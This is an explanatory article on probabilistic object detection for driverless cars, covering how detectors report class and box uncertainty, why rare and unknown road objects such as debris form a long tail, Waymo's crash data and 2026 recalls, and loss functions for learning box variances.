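# Probabilistic object detection and unexpected objects on the road

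## What does an object detector report, and what does a probabilistic one add?

An object detector is a model that takes sensor data, most often a camera image, and returns boxes around the objects in view, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a score between 0 and 1. In an autonomous vehicle, the boxes feed the software that tracks other road users and steers around them. A probabilistic object detector also returns boxes, but it gives each object a probability for every class and a probability distribution over where its edges lie. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) defined the task with robots and driverless cars in mind. A vehicle with a sound estimate of how wrong a detection may be can slow down or rely more on another sensor when the estimated error is high. Another hope is that the estimated error will rise when the vehicle meets something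 absent from its training data.

Suppose a mattress is lying in the lane ahead of a vehicle. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), from the research foundation set up by the American motoring association AAA, estimates that debris played a part in 319,724 crashes and 433 deaths in the United States between 2018 and 2023. AAA's *Road Debris is More than a Nuisance* lists mattresses with furniture, kayaks and barbecue grills under miscellaneous cargo, which accounts for 19% of debris crashes. Suppose also that the vehicle's detector has no class for mattresses because it has learned only seven classes: car, bus, truck, person, rider, bicycle and motorcycle. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) used these classes to compare probabilistic detectors on BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images.

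### From image to boxes

Feng and colleagues built their detectors on RetinaNet, a deliberately simple design from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017). Its first network, the backbone, turns the image into feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell holds 256 numbers describing the patch of image around it. RetinaNet places nine anchors, reference boxes of fixed size and shape, over each cell. A detector of this kind examines about 100,000 candidate locations per image.

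Two small networks then run over the grids. One gives every anchor a score for each class, and the other gives it four numbers that move and stretch it to fit the object. RetinaNet encodes the box in the same way as an older detector, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Two of the numbers shift the anchor's centre, in units of its width and height, and the other two are the logarithms of the factors by which its width and height change. An output of 0.1 for the horizontal shift moves a 100-pixel-wide anchor ten pixels to the right.

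The networks learn from images in which people have drawn a box around every object of the chosen classes. Each anchor's training target depends on its intersection over union (IoU) with those boxes, which is the area the anchor and a box share divided by the area they cover together. RetinaNet trains an anchor with an IoU of at least 0.5 to predict the object's class and position. It trains an anchor whose IoU with every labelled object is below 0.4 to predict "background", a target of zero for all classes. If a mattress lies in a training image, nobody has drawn a box around it, because it belongs to none of the seven classes, so the anchors over it are trained to predict background.

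In use, nearly all the candidates are worthless, so a score threshold removes the weakest. The choice of threshold can vary widely, and Hall and colleagues ran their tests at both 0.5 and 0.05. Several boxes usually remain on each real object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the best-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU (0.5 in Feng and colleagues' comparison), and repeats this with the next-best box left.

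Other detectors produce the same kind of output in different ways. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first narrows about 20,000 anchors to about 2,000 promising regions, partly through NMS, and the second classifies the best of them. DETR, a 2020 detector built on the transformer architecture, makes a fixed 100 predictions per image and learns to avoid duplicates, so it needs no NMS (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022, *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*). *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of YOLO, the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors, that also works without NMS. It notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS. Detectors that use several cameras, or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), return three-dimensional boxes, each with a centre, a size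 and an orientation.

### Hits, misses and mean average precision

Suppose a car occupies a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At the traditional threshold of 0.5, the detection is a true positive. At 0.7, the standard for the BDD100K benchmark, it is a false positive, and the car counts as a missed object (a false negative) unless another box fits it.

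Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes labelled "car". The boxes are ranked by score below. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four cars found so far.

| Score | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
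| 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here each detected car contributes the precision at the point where the detector found it, and the missed car contributes zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP), the field's standard measure of accuracy, averages this over the classes and, in a common version, also over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, RetinaNet reached an mAP of 39.1% in 2017 and the largest YOLO26 model reached 57.5% in 2026, on slightly different sets of test images.

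The measure uses the scores only to rank the boxes, so a detector can do very well on mAP with scores that make no sense as probabilities. Halving every score in the table leaves the result at 0.69, as does removing the fifth box, a false one. When Hall and colleagues lowered the score threshold of their most accurate detector from 0.5 to 0.05, its mAP rose from 37.4% to 39.0%, even though the number of false positives by their own count rose from about 20,000 to 130,000.

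### Why the score is not a probability and the box has no error

Training also gives a reason to distrust the score. A common training loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the right class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence. For example, moving p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without correcting any answers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer image classifier was on average much more confident than it was accurate, while the average confidence of a five-layer network of an older design was about equal to its accuracy. They suggested that reducing the loss in this way explains the overconfidence, but did not claim to have proved it.

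RetinaNet also scores each class independently, from 0 to 1, so one box may get 0.7 for "truck" and 0.6 for "bus". These scores do not form a probability distribution, which is why Huseljic and colleagues left one-stage detectors such as RetinaNet out of their study of class probabilities.

For the box, the network outputs only four numbers, its best guess, with no estimate of how far off they might be. A nearby car in full view and a distant one half hidden behind a van get boxes of the same form, even if the first is accurate to a pixel or two and the second might be off by a third of its width. The planner can't use the class score to judge this error, because a detector can correctly give a high score to a car without locating its edges accurately.

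Hall and colleagues scored detectors on how well their probabilities fit the true outlines of objects. Ordinary detectors scored between 5% and 18%, and two early probabilistic ones between 27% and 45%. Some of the gap comes from the test itself, which has to treat a plain box as near-certain about every pixel and heavily penalizes near-certainty where it is wrong. But a planner that took the box at face value would also have to treat it as near-certain.

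### The probabilistic version of the task

Hall and colleagues' definition requires the detector to supply two things for each known object in the image. The first is a full probability distribution over the class labels, which expresses class uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the object is. The second is a box whose top-left and bottom-right corners are two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, which express box uncertainty, or uncertainty about where the edges lie. Papers often call these "semantic" and "spatial" uncertainty. Each Gaussian has a mean, the best guess for the corner, and a covariance matrix, which gives the size of the likely error in each direction.

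From the two corners follows a probability for every pixel. A pixel at (u′, v′) lies inside the box if the top-left corner is above it and to its left, and the bottom-right corner is below it and to its right. Treating the corners as independent, one multiplies the two probabilities:

$$P(u',v') = \int_0^{v'}\!\!\int_0^{u'} \mathcal{N}_0(u,v)\,du\,dv \;\times\; \int_{v'}^{H}\!\!\int_{u'}^{W} \mathcal{N}_1(u,v)\,du\,dv$$

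where N₀ and N₁ are the densities of the two corners, and W and H are the width and height of the image. Say the best guess puts the left edge of a car at pixel column 100, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and consider points halfway up the car, far from its other edges. A pixel in column 100 then has a 50% chance of lying inside the box, one in column 110 has 84%, and one in column 120 has 98%. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels, column 110 would already be as good as certain. An ordinary detector would have drawn the same rectangle in both cases.

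The idea also applies to three-dimensional boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance to each coordinate of the box's centre and to its length, width and height, and adds a similar term for the vehicle's heading angle.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A detector's output can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the sensor data. When a car is so far away that only a few lidar pulses return from it, the data are too sparse to locate its rear bumper precisely, and more training would not change that. Darkness and occlusion have the same effect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Feng and colleagues give the example of a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. A detector trained only on European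 streets may have no basis for classifying one, even in a sharp image.

Uncertainty about the mattress is mainly epistemic, at least in daylight and at close range. Feng and colleagues write that an object absent from the training data "is expected to show high epistemic uncertainty". The whole safety argument relies on this expectation, but the definition of epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee it, because the network's estimate of that uncertainty can be wrong, like any of its other outputs.

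Good probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of 100 detections given a probability of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Likewise, a range stated to hold the true edge of a box 90% of the time should do so in 90% of cases. But a calibrated detector can still be useless. If 60% of all boxes contain cars, a detector that gives every box a 0.6 probability of "car" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell which boxes contain cars. The predicted distribution also needs to be sharp, meaning as concentrated as the evidence allows.

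A detector may also be well calibrated on images like those it was trained on but lose that calibration under dataset shift, when the data it processes in use differs from its training data. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes both high scores on wrong detections and low scores on correct ones, in a pattern that can differ between classes or object sizes.

Accuracy also fell when Feng and colleagues moved their ordinary RetinaNet from BDD100K to two other driving datasets. Its mAP on cars and people went from 40.6% to 37.1% on one and to 5.3% on the other. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and found that mAP was 50% to 63% lower at night. The average gap between score and actual correctness stayed near 0.02 for the YOLO models in every kind of weather.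 For Faster R-CNN it grew from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR it grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Their DETR was weak even in clear weather, so its figures may reflect that training run more than the design.

### No place for "none of these"

A car at night is a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a mattress is an unknown object, meaning one that belongs to none of the detector's training classes. Papers also use the term "out-of-distribution object". Huseljic and colleagues give the example of a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a detector trained only on cars and pedestrians. Ideally, they write, the network would detect that something is wrong and leave the decision to the driver.

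The task definition does not cover this case, because it requires a distribution over the known classes for each known object. If those are the seven road-user classes and their probabilities must add up to one, the detector has to describe the mattress as some mixture of car, truck, person and the rest. It might assign 0.5 to "truck" and spread the remainder over the other classes, which at least looks uncertain, but it might also confidently assign 0.9 to "truck".

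Many detectors also have a "background" class, but it covers everything outside the labelled classes, so it doesn't distinguish an unexpected object such as a mattress from bare asphalt. Even the first stage of Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain an object of any class, learns to separate the labelled classes from everything else.

When RetinaNet's separate class scores for a box are all low, which could mean "none of these", the score threshold in practice deletes the box and its uncertainty estimate. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied. The planner therefore receives the same output whether the lane is clear or contains a mattress the detector missed.

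An engineer can add an eighth class called "other". The detector must then learn it from whatever debris somebody has photographed and labelled, perhaps mattresses, ladders and burst tyres. How much the class would help with the next strange object depends on how many kinds of strange object there are.

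## Why might the variety of unexpected road objects be nearly unbounded?

An "other" class helps only as far as the debris in its training images resembles the debris that vehicles meet later. The argument that no such collection can be good enough runs like this:

1. The features of objects combine freely, so the number of possible kinds is enormous.
2. Most kinds are rare, and a vehicle may drive for years without meeting a given one.
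3. Taken together, the rare kinds still make up a share of encounters that is too large to ignore.
4. So no finite list of training examples covers what a vehicle will meet.

If eight features describe an object in the road (its size, material, posture, state of damage and so on) and each can take ten values, there are 100 million combinations. A ninth such feature would raise the total to a billion. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, relate the complexity of driving to the "curse of dimensionality", in which the amount of data a model needs often grows exponentially with the number of variables.

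Most of these combinations make no difference to a detector. A detector that has learned to recognize white mattresses will probably recognize a blue one too. But engineers can't always tell in advance which differences matter. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, recalls in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently contained neither rain nor construction zones.

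Objects found in any good training set, such as people, poles and stop signs, can also combine into something new. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns it to "slow".

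How much a long list of rare kinds matters depends on their combined frequency. If there were infinitely many kinds of debris, each half as common as the one before, the twenty most common kinds would cover all but about one encounter in a million. By contrast, in a distribution with a long tail, or heavy tail, the rare kinds together account for a large share of encounters.

Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data on unusual driving situations, told Tech Brew (2026) that carmakers have found the reliability that driving requires to be closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. If one encounter in a thousand involved an unfamiliar object, a vehicle that mishandled even a tenth of those encounters would already fall short of 99.997%.

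One reply is that a car can avoid an object without identifying it. If its lidar measures something solid and half a metre high across the lane, the car can brake without knowing that it is a mattress, and some detectors look for objects without classifying them. This weakens the argument considerably when the object is large, solid and stationary, but less when the right response depends on the kind of object. Braking hard on a busy road makes sense for a concrete block but is dangerous for an empty plastic bag, and a deer, unlike a mattress, may move.

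### Two fleets with the same rate of surprises

Koopman worked through the arithmetic of the heavy-tail argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. In a simple version, two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The surprises have 10 equally common causes in one fleet and 100,000 in the other. Engineers then find and permanently fix 10 causes in each fleet.

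| | 10 causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises before any fix | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Miles between surprises with the same cause | 10 million | 100 billion |
| Share of surprises left after ten fixes | 0% | 99.99% |
| Miles between surprises after ten fixes | no more surprises | 1,000,100 |

The two fleets start with the same safety record. After the same amount of repair work, one has no surprises left, while the other drives 100 miles further between surprises than before.

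More driving helps, but slowly. If cause *i* turns up λᵢ times per mile and engineers fix it the first time they see it, the expected rate of surprises after *t* miles is

$$R(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

because the exponential term is the probability that cause *i* has not turned up yet. For *K* equally common causes with a total rate of λ, this becomes λe^(−λt/K), so the distance needed for a given improvement is proportional to *K*. To get rid of 90% of the surprises, the fleet with 10 causes has to drive about 23 million miles and the fleet with 100,000 causes about 230 billion.

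Koopman's example compares 100 causes of surprises with 100,000 over a billion miles of testing. In both cases, a surprise occurs every 1 million miles on average. If there are 100 causes, each turns up about ten times, so with luck engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000, only about 1% turn up, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises to 1.01 million miles.

Real causes are not equally common, so a fleet that fixes the common ones first will improve quickly, then more and more slowly. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The warning depends on roads having a heavy tail, which the arithmetic does not establish, and Koopman's 2018 slide on the real world had a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". By 2026 Koopman was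 more definite, writing of "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases".

The arithmetic also assumes, optimistically, that every fix works. Koopman doubts this for systems in which a single network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. Koopman cites a news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train the robotaxis (driverless taxis) of the Google subsidiary Waymo to stop for school buses.

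### How much of the tail is still unseen?

An operator can estimate how much is missing from its list without waiting for crashes. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of observations and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can remove one observation from the log at random and treat it as the next one. It would be new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of *n*₁ of the *N* observations.

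Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters with objects lying in the road, and 400 kinds of object appear exactly once in the log. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 400/10,000, or 4%.

That 4% is compatible with very different tails. There might be about 3,100 equally common kinds in all. Or the number of kinds seen might keep growing with the square root of the number of encounters, from 800 after 10,000 encounters to 8,000 after a million. The estimates would then change as follows.

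| Encounters logged | Chance of a new kind, 3,100 equally common kinds | Chance of a new kind, square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 0.16% | 2.8% |
| 40,000 | 0.0003% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.4% |

If the number of kinds of object seen grows with the square root of the amount of data logged, the fleet never runs out of new kinds, and it needs a hundred times as much data to make them ten times rarer. If there were instead a fixed number of equally common kinds, new ones would stop appearing almost as soon as the fleet had doubled its log.

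The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same roads and seasons as the log, so it does not apply to a new city. It also depends on how finely people divide the kinds. New kinds will keep appearing for a very long time if every make of mattress is listed separately, but will soon stop if everything is grouped as "soft debris". For safety, two objects should count as the same kind if a detector that has learned to detect one also detects the other, which nobody can judge without testing the detector.

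Outsiders would struggle to do this calculation for a real fleet. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), who work at Waymo, point out that public crash reports don't even include the mileage needed to work out ordinary crash rates.

### Why rare examples teach a network so little

Koopman is mostly concerned with kinds of object that are missing from the training data. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe a problem that remains when a kind appears in the data, but rarely. They write that the shape of the distribution, long-tailed or not, "is not essential to the issue at hand". They attribute the problem to the rarity of critical events in a very complex environment.

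A network learns by gradient descent. At each step, the training software estimates in which direction to adjust the network's parameters by averaging over *n* examples:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

where *Y*ᵢ is the adjustment that example *i* calls for. Suppose that only a small share *p* of examples carries information about critical events, and that the adjustments from all the others average out to zero. In any finite batch they don't cancel exactly, and what is left over is noise that can drown the useful signal.

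Liu and Feng compare this average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. Both have the same expected value. But if rare and ordinary examples call for adjustments of about the same size, the variances satisfy

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all examples}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rare examples only}}$$

If one example in a million matters, the variance of the ordinary average is at least a million times higher, and training needs a million times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well.

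Liu and Feng acknowledge that the equal-size assumption is most plausible at the start of training, because the network's parameters are random. Once the network handles ordinary images well, they produce only small adjustments, while an object it has missed produces a large one. The true penalty later in training is therefore probably smaller than the formula suggests.

Engineers can also rebalance the data, for example by showing the model rare classes more often. According to Liu and Feng, existing rebalancing methods usually handle imbalances below 1,000 to 1, but those in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. Training on the rare examples alone would reduce the noise, but someone first has to identify them, which is hard when an object such as a mattress counts as background in the training images.

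Human drivers can handle rare objects they never saw while learning. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, which can include only a small fraction of what they will later meet. They suggest that models with better general reasoning, such as those trained on both images and text, might also manage without task-specific examples of everything.

Koopman agrees that people muddle through novel situations, partly because they notice something odd and slow down. Koopman once slowed for a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and only then realized that a nearly invisible leash was stretched between them. A good uncertainty estimate would give a vehicle a similar reason to slow down.

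### Why test driving cannot settle the matter quickly

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. If a vehicle gets through any one mile without a failure with probability *R*, it gets through *n* miles with probability *R*ⁿ. The number of failure-free miles needed to show a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C* is therefore

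$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true fatality rate is 20% lower than the human one, the fleet must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence, which would take the same hundred vehicles about 500 years.

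In March 2026, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as much as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. At that rate, 11 billion miles would still take about 50 years, and the software would change many times in that period. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 161 million miles, a total Waymo has already passed, are enough to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the rate of reported injuries.

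Even a precise crash rate combines crashes from all causes. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and AAA's estimate of debris crashes implies that they have a crash involving miscellaneous cargo, the category that includes mattresses, roughly once every 300 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in total up to June 2026. If robotaxis were exactly as good as people at avoiding such cargo, we would expect about one crash of this kind over that distance, which is too few to tell whether they are better or worse.

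Engineers can simulate rare scenes instead of waiting for them. DNV, a company that assesses industrial risks, gives the example of a car following another that may brake abruptly. Random tests based on normal driving produce almost only safe cases, so DNV looks for ways to focus on dangerous ones while still estimating how often they would happen in normal driving. A standard method is importance sampling. If the simulator produces a certain kind of hard braking a thousand times as often as real traffic does, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

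According to Liu and Feng, this becomes very inefficient in complex scenes, which is why many such tests cover only short stretches of driving with few moving objects. They report that their learning method greatly reduces the problem.

Importance sampling has a harder limit, because it requires the engineer to know how common a scene is in reality, and nobody knows that for an object nobody has considered. Koopman said in his 2018 talk that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Generative AI may ease this limit, since it can compose scenes that no engineer has described. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) how it uses generative AI to find and resolve rare failures. Koopman expects AI-generated data to help with new combinations of familiar things, but he bets that it won't be sufficient because generative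 models are themselves statistical.

### New objects and changed conditions

Engineers call rare and difficult situations corner cases or edge cases. Older classifications sort them by level, from faulty pixels and unusual weather to unknown objects and dangerous sequences of events. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that these classifications are based on what people find difficult and don't account for what the training data contain. One classification treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have automated systems that operate only in traffic jams.

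Schmidt and colleagues instead define an image *x* with label *y* as a corner case if their joint probability in the training data, *P*(*x*, *y*), is close to zero. A mattress on a sunny street is a semantic corner case, because the object is new but the image as a whole looks familiar. For a detector trained in clear weather, cars in fog are a covariate corner case, because the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, and a mattress in fog is both kinds.

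On this definition, fog stops being a corner case once engineers add enough foggy images to the training data. There are fairly few common kinds of weather and lighting, and each affects the whole image, so a company can plan to collect examples of them. Adding images of mattresses helps less, because they don't cover ladders, kayaks and the many other things that can fall off a truck. The long-tail argument is therefore stronger for new objects than for changed conditions, though conditions can also combine and vary by degree.

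For the same reason, restricting where and when vehicles drive helps only partly. An operator can park its vehicles when there is fog or keep them within a district it has mapped in detail, but other people's trucks can still lose their loads there. The restrictions also loosen as companies expand. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in August 2026 and that its vehicles "keep encountering new and unexpected situations". Waymo is also preparing to operate in London, Munich and Singapore.

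### What robotaxis have met so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes there with a benchmark for human drivers on the same types of road, excluding freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
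| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo made these calculations itself, but they use crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police, but does not make this correction in the other two rows.

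The result for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 implied by the benchmark. With so few crashes, chance alone could move the count to anywhere between one and nine, still far below 58. Waymo seems to be much safer than human drivers on these streets. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the vehicles travel only on pre-mapped urban roads.

The best-documented failures of 2026 mostly involved familiar objects in situations that the vehicles misread or mishandled. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

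The problem returned, with at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo then updated its software to reduce its vehicles' exposure to closed freeway lanes. A few days later, three vehicles entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed off with cones. Koopman's warning that a fix may not work applies at least to the first attempt.

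California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

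### Failures to perceive and failures to decide

A vehicle's software can fail at perception, by missing a mattress on the road or mistaking it for something harmless, or at decision-making, by recognising the mattress and still choosing the wrong action. The long-tail argument covers both kinds of failure, but a better object detector can fix only failures of perception.

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, in which a robotaxi queried a remote human assistant about whether it had encountered a school bus with active signals, then drove past the stopped bus. The software had evidently detected the bus and was uncertain how to respond, so the incident looks like a failure in deciding what to do. Koopman blames the remote assistance. School buses are also not especially rare, and Tech Brew observes that many robotaxi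 mishaps involve situations too common to count as edge cases.

The closed lanes are harder to classify. The California regulator faulted the vehicles for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" them, which covers both kinds of failure. A vehicle that detects every cone still has to infer that a row of them closes the lane. An uncertainty estimate for each object might not reveal the problem, because the detector could be rightly certain about every cone.

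So the incidents fit Koopman's point about new combinations of ordinary things better than they fit the idea of an endless supply of strange objects. They are only weak evidence against that idea, though, because a robotaxi that bumps over a piece of debris at low speed may go unreported, while one in a closed freeway lane attracts the police and the press.

Waymo's low crash rates suggest that the risk from the remaining rare objects may be tolerable, however many kinds there are. Its crash counts include the harm from every unfamiliar object that its vehicles hit, and the total is small. The conclusion about training lists still holds, but it matters less for safety on the streets where Waymo collected the data.

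In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in net statistical harm "only the starting point". Koopman agrees that companies don't have to catch every edge case, but thinks they are easily a decade away from catching enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk, if they can do it at all. We can't judge this for freeways from the crash data, because the benchmark leaves them out. High speeds there also leave much less time to react to an unexpected object.

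An average per mile also hides failures that affect many vehicles at once. Vehicles that run the same software are likely to fail in the same situations. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* recounts how hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and blocked traffic across San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025.

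## How can a detector learn to state the error of its own boxes?

The most common way to make a detector predict the likely error of a box is to add four outputs to the four that describe the box's position and size. Each new output is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a Gaussian distribution for one coordinate, and the original output is the mean.

Training is the hard part, because people who label driving images can draw a box around each car but can't label how far off the detector will be. In *Can We Trust You?*, a paper on lidar detection, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) note that there is no ground truth for the variances. The network has to learn them from its own errors on the training images, and how well that works depends on the loss.

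### Negative log-likelihood

Most probabilistic detectors train with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted distribution gives to the true value. For one coordinate with true value *y*, predicted mean *μ* and predicted variance *σ*², it is, apart from a constant,

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\log \sigma^2}{2}$$

The first term penalizes errors that are large compared with the predicted standard deviation. The second penalizes large standard deviations, because otherwise the network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting a very large variance for every box.

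Suppose the detector misplaces an edge by 10 pixels.

| Stated standard deviation | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 pixels | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 pixels | 0.005 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the error. Understating the error tenfold adds about 47 to the loss, while overstating it tenfold adds only 1.8. This is because the first term grows with the square of the understatement, and the second only with the logarithm of the overstatement.

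The network can learn the typical size of its error on cars that look alike. It can't predict its exact error on a given car, because then it could correct the box. If it misses the right edges of half-hidden cars by 4, 8 and 12 pixels equally often, the loss is lowest when the network predicts a variance of (16 + 64 + 144) / 3 ≈ 75, a standard deviation of 8.6 pixels.

The variance also affects how the network learns the boxes. The gradient for the predicted mean is proportional to (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*², so for the same error, an object with a standard deviation of 10 contributes a hundredth as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. Choi, Chun and colleagues (2019) argue in *Gaussian YOLOv3* that this makes detectors more accurate because noisy examples disturb training less.

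Training with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can also backfire. Early in training nearly all errors are large, and the network can reduce its loss by raising the variances, which shrinks the gradients that would improve the boxes. That may be why Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, had to phase in NLL slowly to make two of their detectors converge. Halfway through the phase-in, the ordinary box loss still had 91% of the weight.

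### Gaussian YOLOv3 and the KL loss

Choi and colleagues added the four variances to YOLOv3, the 2018 version of YOLO. They changed only the final layer, so computation rose by just 0.04%. YOLOv3 ranks boxes by the product of two scores, one for the presence of an object and one for its class. Their detector, Gaussian YOLOv3, multiplies this product by one minus the average box uncertainty, which the network outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. A box with a high class score but uncertain edges therefore drops in the ranking.

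On the BDD100K test images, mAP rose from 14.9% to 18.4%. On the validation images, where a correct box needed an IoU of 0.75, false positives fell from 86,380 to 51,296, while correct detections rose from 57,261 to 59,724. Simply lowering a detector's scores can also reduce false positives, but it normally reduces correct detections too.

These figures show that the variances are useful for ranking boxes, not that their values are right. Choi and colleagues found that cars with lower stated uncertainty had a higher average IoU, but that would also be true if every standard deviation were three times too small.

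In *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2018) derived almost the same loss from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the labelled box is a distribution with all its probability at one point, minimizing its divergence from the predicted Gaussian means minimizing the same two terms as in NLL.

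Their other idea was variance voting, which refines a box using its neighbours and gives more weight to those with small variances. Suppose one box puts the left edge at pixel 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and its neighbour puts it at 112 with a standard deviation of 10. Weighting each position by one over its variance puts the refined edge at 102.4. On COCO, the KL loss alone raised mAP from 38.6% to 39.5%. Adding variance voting and a gentler form of NMS raised it to 40.4%. The gain was much larger, 6.2 points, when only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.9 counted as correct.

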